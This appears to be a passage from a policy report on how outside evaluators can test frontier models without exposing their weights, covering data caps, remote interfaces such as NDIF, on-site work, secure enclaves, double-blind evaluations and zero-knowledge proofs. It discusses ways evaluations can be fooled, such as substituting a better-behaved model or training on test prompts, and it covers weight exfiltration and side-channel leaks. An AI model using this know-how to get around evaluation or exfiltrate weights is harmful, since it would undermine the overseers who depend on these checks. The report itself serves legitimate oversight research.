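Developers usually combine several protections. For example, when Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it limited the flow of data out of the systems holding the weights and required two people to authorise access to them. Each protection hampers some evaluations more than others.

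| Protection | What it does | Evaluations it hampers most |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Cuts the machines holding the weights off from the internet | All remote testing, and tests of agents on real websites |
| Cap on outgoing data | Limits how fast data can leave those machines | Exporting activations or gradients to analyse elsewhere |
| Approval by two people | Requires a second employee to agree before anyone uses the weights | Fine-tuning and other work that takes many separate runs |
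| Narrow interface | Lets users run only fixed commands, such as sending a prompt | Probes, steering, gradient search and NLAs |

Prompting is affected least, because prompts and replies are small and require no access to the model's internals. Approvals delay tampering tests most. If a second employee spent ten minutes approving each of TamperBench's 360 runs, the approvals would take 60 hours, so the developer would have to approve runs in batches.

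A commercial model also has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND thought nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

### Why the analysis has to move to the data

A cap on outgoing data is a particular problem for interpretability, because activations take up so much space. The ones that Goodfire recorded from a single layer of Kimi K2 filled 33 terabytes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an evaluator could download them over a link of 100 megabits per second. The download would take

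33 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10⁸ bits per second = 2.64 million seconds ≈ 31 days

That is longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

A link a hundred times faster would cut the download to about seven hours, but it would also let a thief copy the weights faster. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in under two days over the slow link and in under half an hour over the fast one. Any link that can carry the activations in a reasonable time can carry the weights in much less time.

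Evaluators can avoid this problem by running their analysis where the activations already are and exporting only the results. A linear probe for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B consists of 5,121 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. If a developer limited exports to one megabyte a day, an evaluator could export about 50 such probes daily, while a thief would need more than 5,000 years to export 2 terabytes.

Larger tools, such as sparse autoencoders and NLAs, would have to stay inside. A cap also doesn't protect secrets that fit into a few bytes, such as the width of the residual stream. To protect those, the developer has to check the content of each experiment's output as well as its size.

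There are four main ways to arrange this kind of work.

| Approach | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees | Largest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The results that the interface returns | The tests and the results | An open model with 405 billion weights |
| On-site work | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Usually the tests and the results | METR's review of Anthropic, which did not cover weights or activations |
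| Secure enclave | The agreed results | Only what both sides agree to release | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one GPU |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A result and a proof that it is correct | Usually the tests and the results | Not yet practical for frontier models |

### Running approved experiments remotely

Evaluators can run experiments on a model through a remote interface while the model stays on the developer's machines. Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed a "research API" of this kind in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, after reviewing published papers and interviewing researchers. It would let trusted outsiders see token scores, fine-tune the model and keep working on one version after the developer releases the next. Bucknall and Trager left access to activations out of the core features, but thought it could become important if interpretability methods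 matured.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with public funding, already offers access to the activations of open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how an experiment runs on it.

1. A researcher writes Python code with NNsight, NDIF's programming library. The code specifies which activations to read or change and which results to keep.
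2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which lists the operations and the points where they attach to the model, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already loaded on its GPUs. They carry out the operations while the model runs.
4. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

Sharing one loaded copy of the model keeps costs low for researchers. The connection adds roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. In the team's tests, working remotely was faster than loading and running the model locally for models with about 3 billion weights or more. NDIF was also much faster at changing activations than Petals, an earlier service that sends the activations to the researcher's computer and back. This is further evidence for running the analysis where the data is.

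NDIF has run Llama 3.1 405B, so the method works on large models. Its publicly funded computers are open to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

NDIF doesn't host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system without giving up control of their weights. That seems right, but a company would first have to block some operations and limit what the system returns. NDIF lets users save activations and work with a copy of the weights, which is harmless when anyone can download the model. The graph should make these restrictions easier to enforce, since software can check a list of known operations more reliably than a free-form program.

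Developers have had similar tools for years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention Garçon, an internal Anthropic system from 2021 that lets the company's researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. It would not be safe to open to outsiders as it stands, but developers can clearly do the basic engineering.

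The main drawback is that the host sees everything the evaluator does. The evaluator also has to trust the host to run the right model. A developer that wanted to cheat could train on the test prompts or substitute a better-behaved model.

### Working on the developer's premises

On-site work relies more on overseeing people than on software. The developer vets the evaluators and has them sign confidentiality agreements. They work on monitored company laptops or in a supervised room, using temporary accounts that give access only to the material they need. The developer logs what they do and can check what they take away.

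Other industries already work this way. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the "clean rooms" in which companies examine each other's secrets before a merger, and to the inspectors embedded in American nuclear plants and major banks. They also suggest dividing the most sensitive information among several auditors. That limits what any one auditor can leak, but could also stop an auditor from noticing a problem that is visible only when the information is combined.

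Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the most secure option but currently unfeasible, because governments might regard foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These objections apply mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. The six METR staff with employee-like access to Anthropic show that a voluntary arrangement is possible.

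On-site work needs no new technology and in principle allows any method. The main burden is staff time for vetting, supervision and support. The developer still has to trust evaluators not to repeat what they learn, and evaluators have to trust that they are being shown the right model. They also usually can't hide their tests from the developer.

### Secure enclaves and double-blind tests

Evaluators often want to keep their tests secret because a developer that sees the questions could train on them, even by accident. If evaluators send prompts through an ordinary interface, the developer can read them. A double-blind evaluation hides the tests from the developer while also preventing the evaluator from taking the model.

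The leading way to give evaluators this access while protecting the weights is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can then check that the chip is genuine and that the software is the version they agreed to, which is called attestation.

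Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure.

1. One side rents an enclave. This gives it no special power over the test except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the expected one.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
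4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide sensitive parts, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial of enclaves in 2024, in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Moving data and computing took only 71 seconds of that, and most of the rest went on agreeing what to run. A test on five rows gives little idea of how long a full evaluation would take. Both sides could also see the model's architecture.

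Google DeepMind went much further in August 2026, with a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content.

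The enclave used one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The technical report puts the slowdown at less than 5 per cent, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measured in the pilot. The report doesn't include the number of prompts or the scores, so although it is evidence that the method works, it can't be used to judge Gemini's safety.

### How blind was the double-blind test?

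OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies, and neither evaluator could see the weights. Both claims are probably true, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

An enclave is secure as long as the chip maker and the cloud company don't work together against the user. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. The team also found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

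The pilot therefore protects well against prompts leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would remove part of the problem. Enclaves have also had flaws, including attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or other side effects.

The Gemini pilot was also limited to black-box testing. An enclave could in principle run probes, steering or fine-tuning alongside the model, but the two sides would have to agree on which results could leave the enclave. Raw activations would reveal to the evaluator some of the trade secrets the enclave was meant to protect.

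Scale is the other open problem. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model needs at least 13 of the GPUs used in the pilot, before counting the memory needed to process text. The enclave must then cover all the GPUs and the connections between them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step.

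Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for the developer to check whether the evaluator graded the replies correctly, or to fix the flaws that the tests exposed. The developer can't see whether someone is misusing the model, either. This is a serious drawback for helpful-only versions, because the enclave would hide a malicious evaluator's conversations from the developer. Releasing only scores would reduce this danger, but it would also stop honest evaluators from reading the replies and noticing something unexpected.

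### Proofs that reveal only the result

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a tamper-evident fingerprint of the model. It then runs an agreed test and computes a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced the reported score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The main advantage is that nobody has to trust a chip maker, a cloud company or the developer's account of the test. But the proof applies only to the model with that fingerprint, so users could be getting a different one unless the developer also proves which model runs its public service.

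Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that these proofs needed more research before they would be efficient enough to use at scale. A proof has to account for each of the billions of operations a large model performs per token. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, could hide both the model and the tests, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

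Even a proof that took little compute would suit only some evaluations. The two sides have to specify the computation beforehand, which works well for a fixed benchmark. But an auditor looking for an unknown flaw chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, so would need a new proof each time.

### How much is only a matter of implementation?

Many evaluators argue that the technology for deeper access largely exists but that developers have not used it. Charnock and colleagues think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably handle the security risks. Trask and colleagues say in their 2026 report that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main bottleneck for double-blind tests.

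This argument is strongest for remote experiments. NDIF has run them on a model with 405 billion weights, and at least one leading developer built similar tools for its own staff years ago. Developers' most convincing objection is to handing over the weights, which a remote interface doesn't require. A probe's score reveals almost nothing about the weights, and a strict limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to steal them through the interface.

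Developers still have reason to be careful, because an interface that runs outsiders' experiments next to the weights gives attackers another way in. A single bug could defeat the limits on what it returns, and attackers could also steal an evaluator's account. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, describes protecting weights without harming performance or availability as a new technical challenge. In October, AISI reported that it had tightened security for its own evaluations but still had work to do.

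The argument is weaker for double-blind tests of the largest models. Nobody has publicly shown an enclave working across a large cluster, and the strongest version of the design requires developers to rewrite or disclose code they currently keep secret. Governments are supporting this work. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer and the owner of the test data. But double-blind testing and proofs are both still partly research problems.

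Trade secrets will remain an obstacle to access whatever technology is used, because evaluators who learn enough to judge a model will also learn something about how it works. Contracts and vetting can reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it. Some of these secrets could help others build dangerous models, but many matter mainly to competitors. A developer that cites security when refusing access should therefore say which kind of secret it is protecting.

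Developers and evaluators also don't need to solve every problem before they start. To train a lie detector on transcripts they are happy to share, evaluators need access to activations but don't need to keep their tests secret, so a remote interface would be enough. They could use enclaves only for private benchmarks, and work on site with helpful-only models, because the developer has good reason to watch what evaluators do with those.
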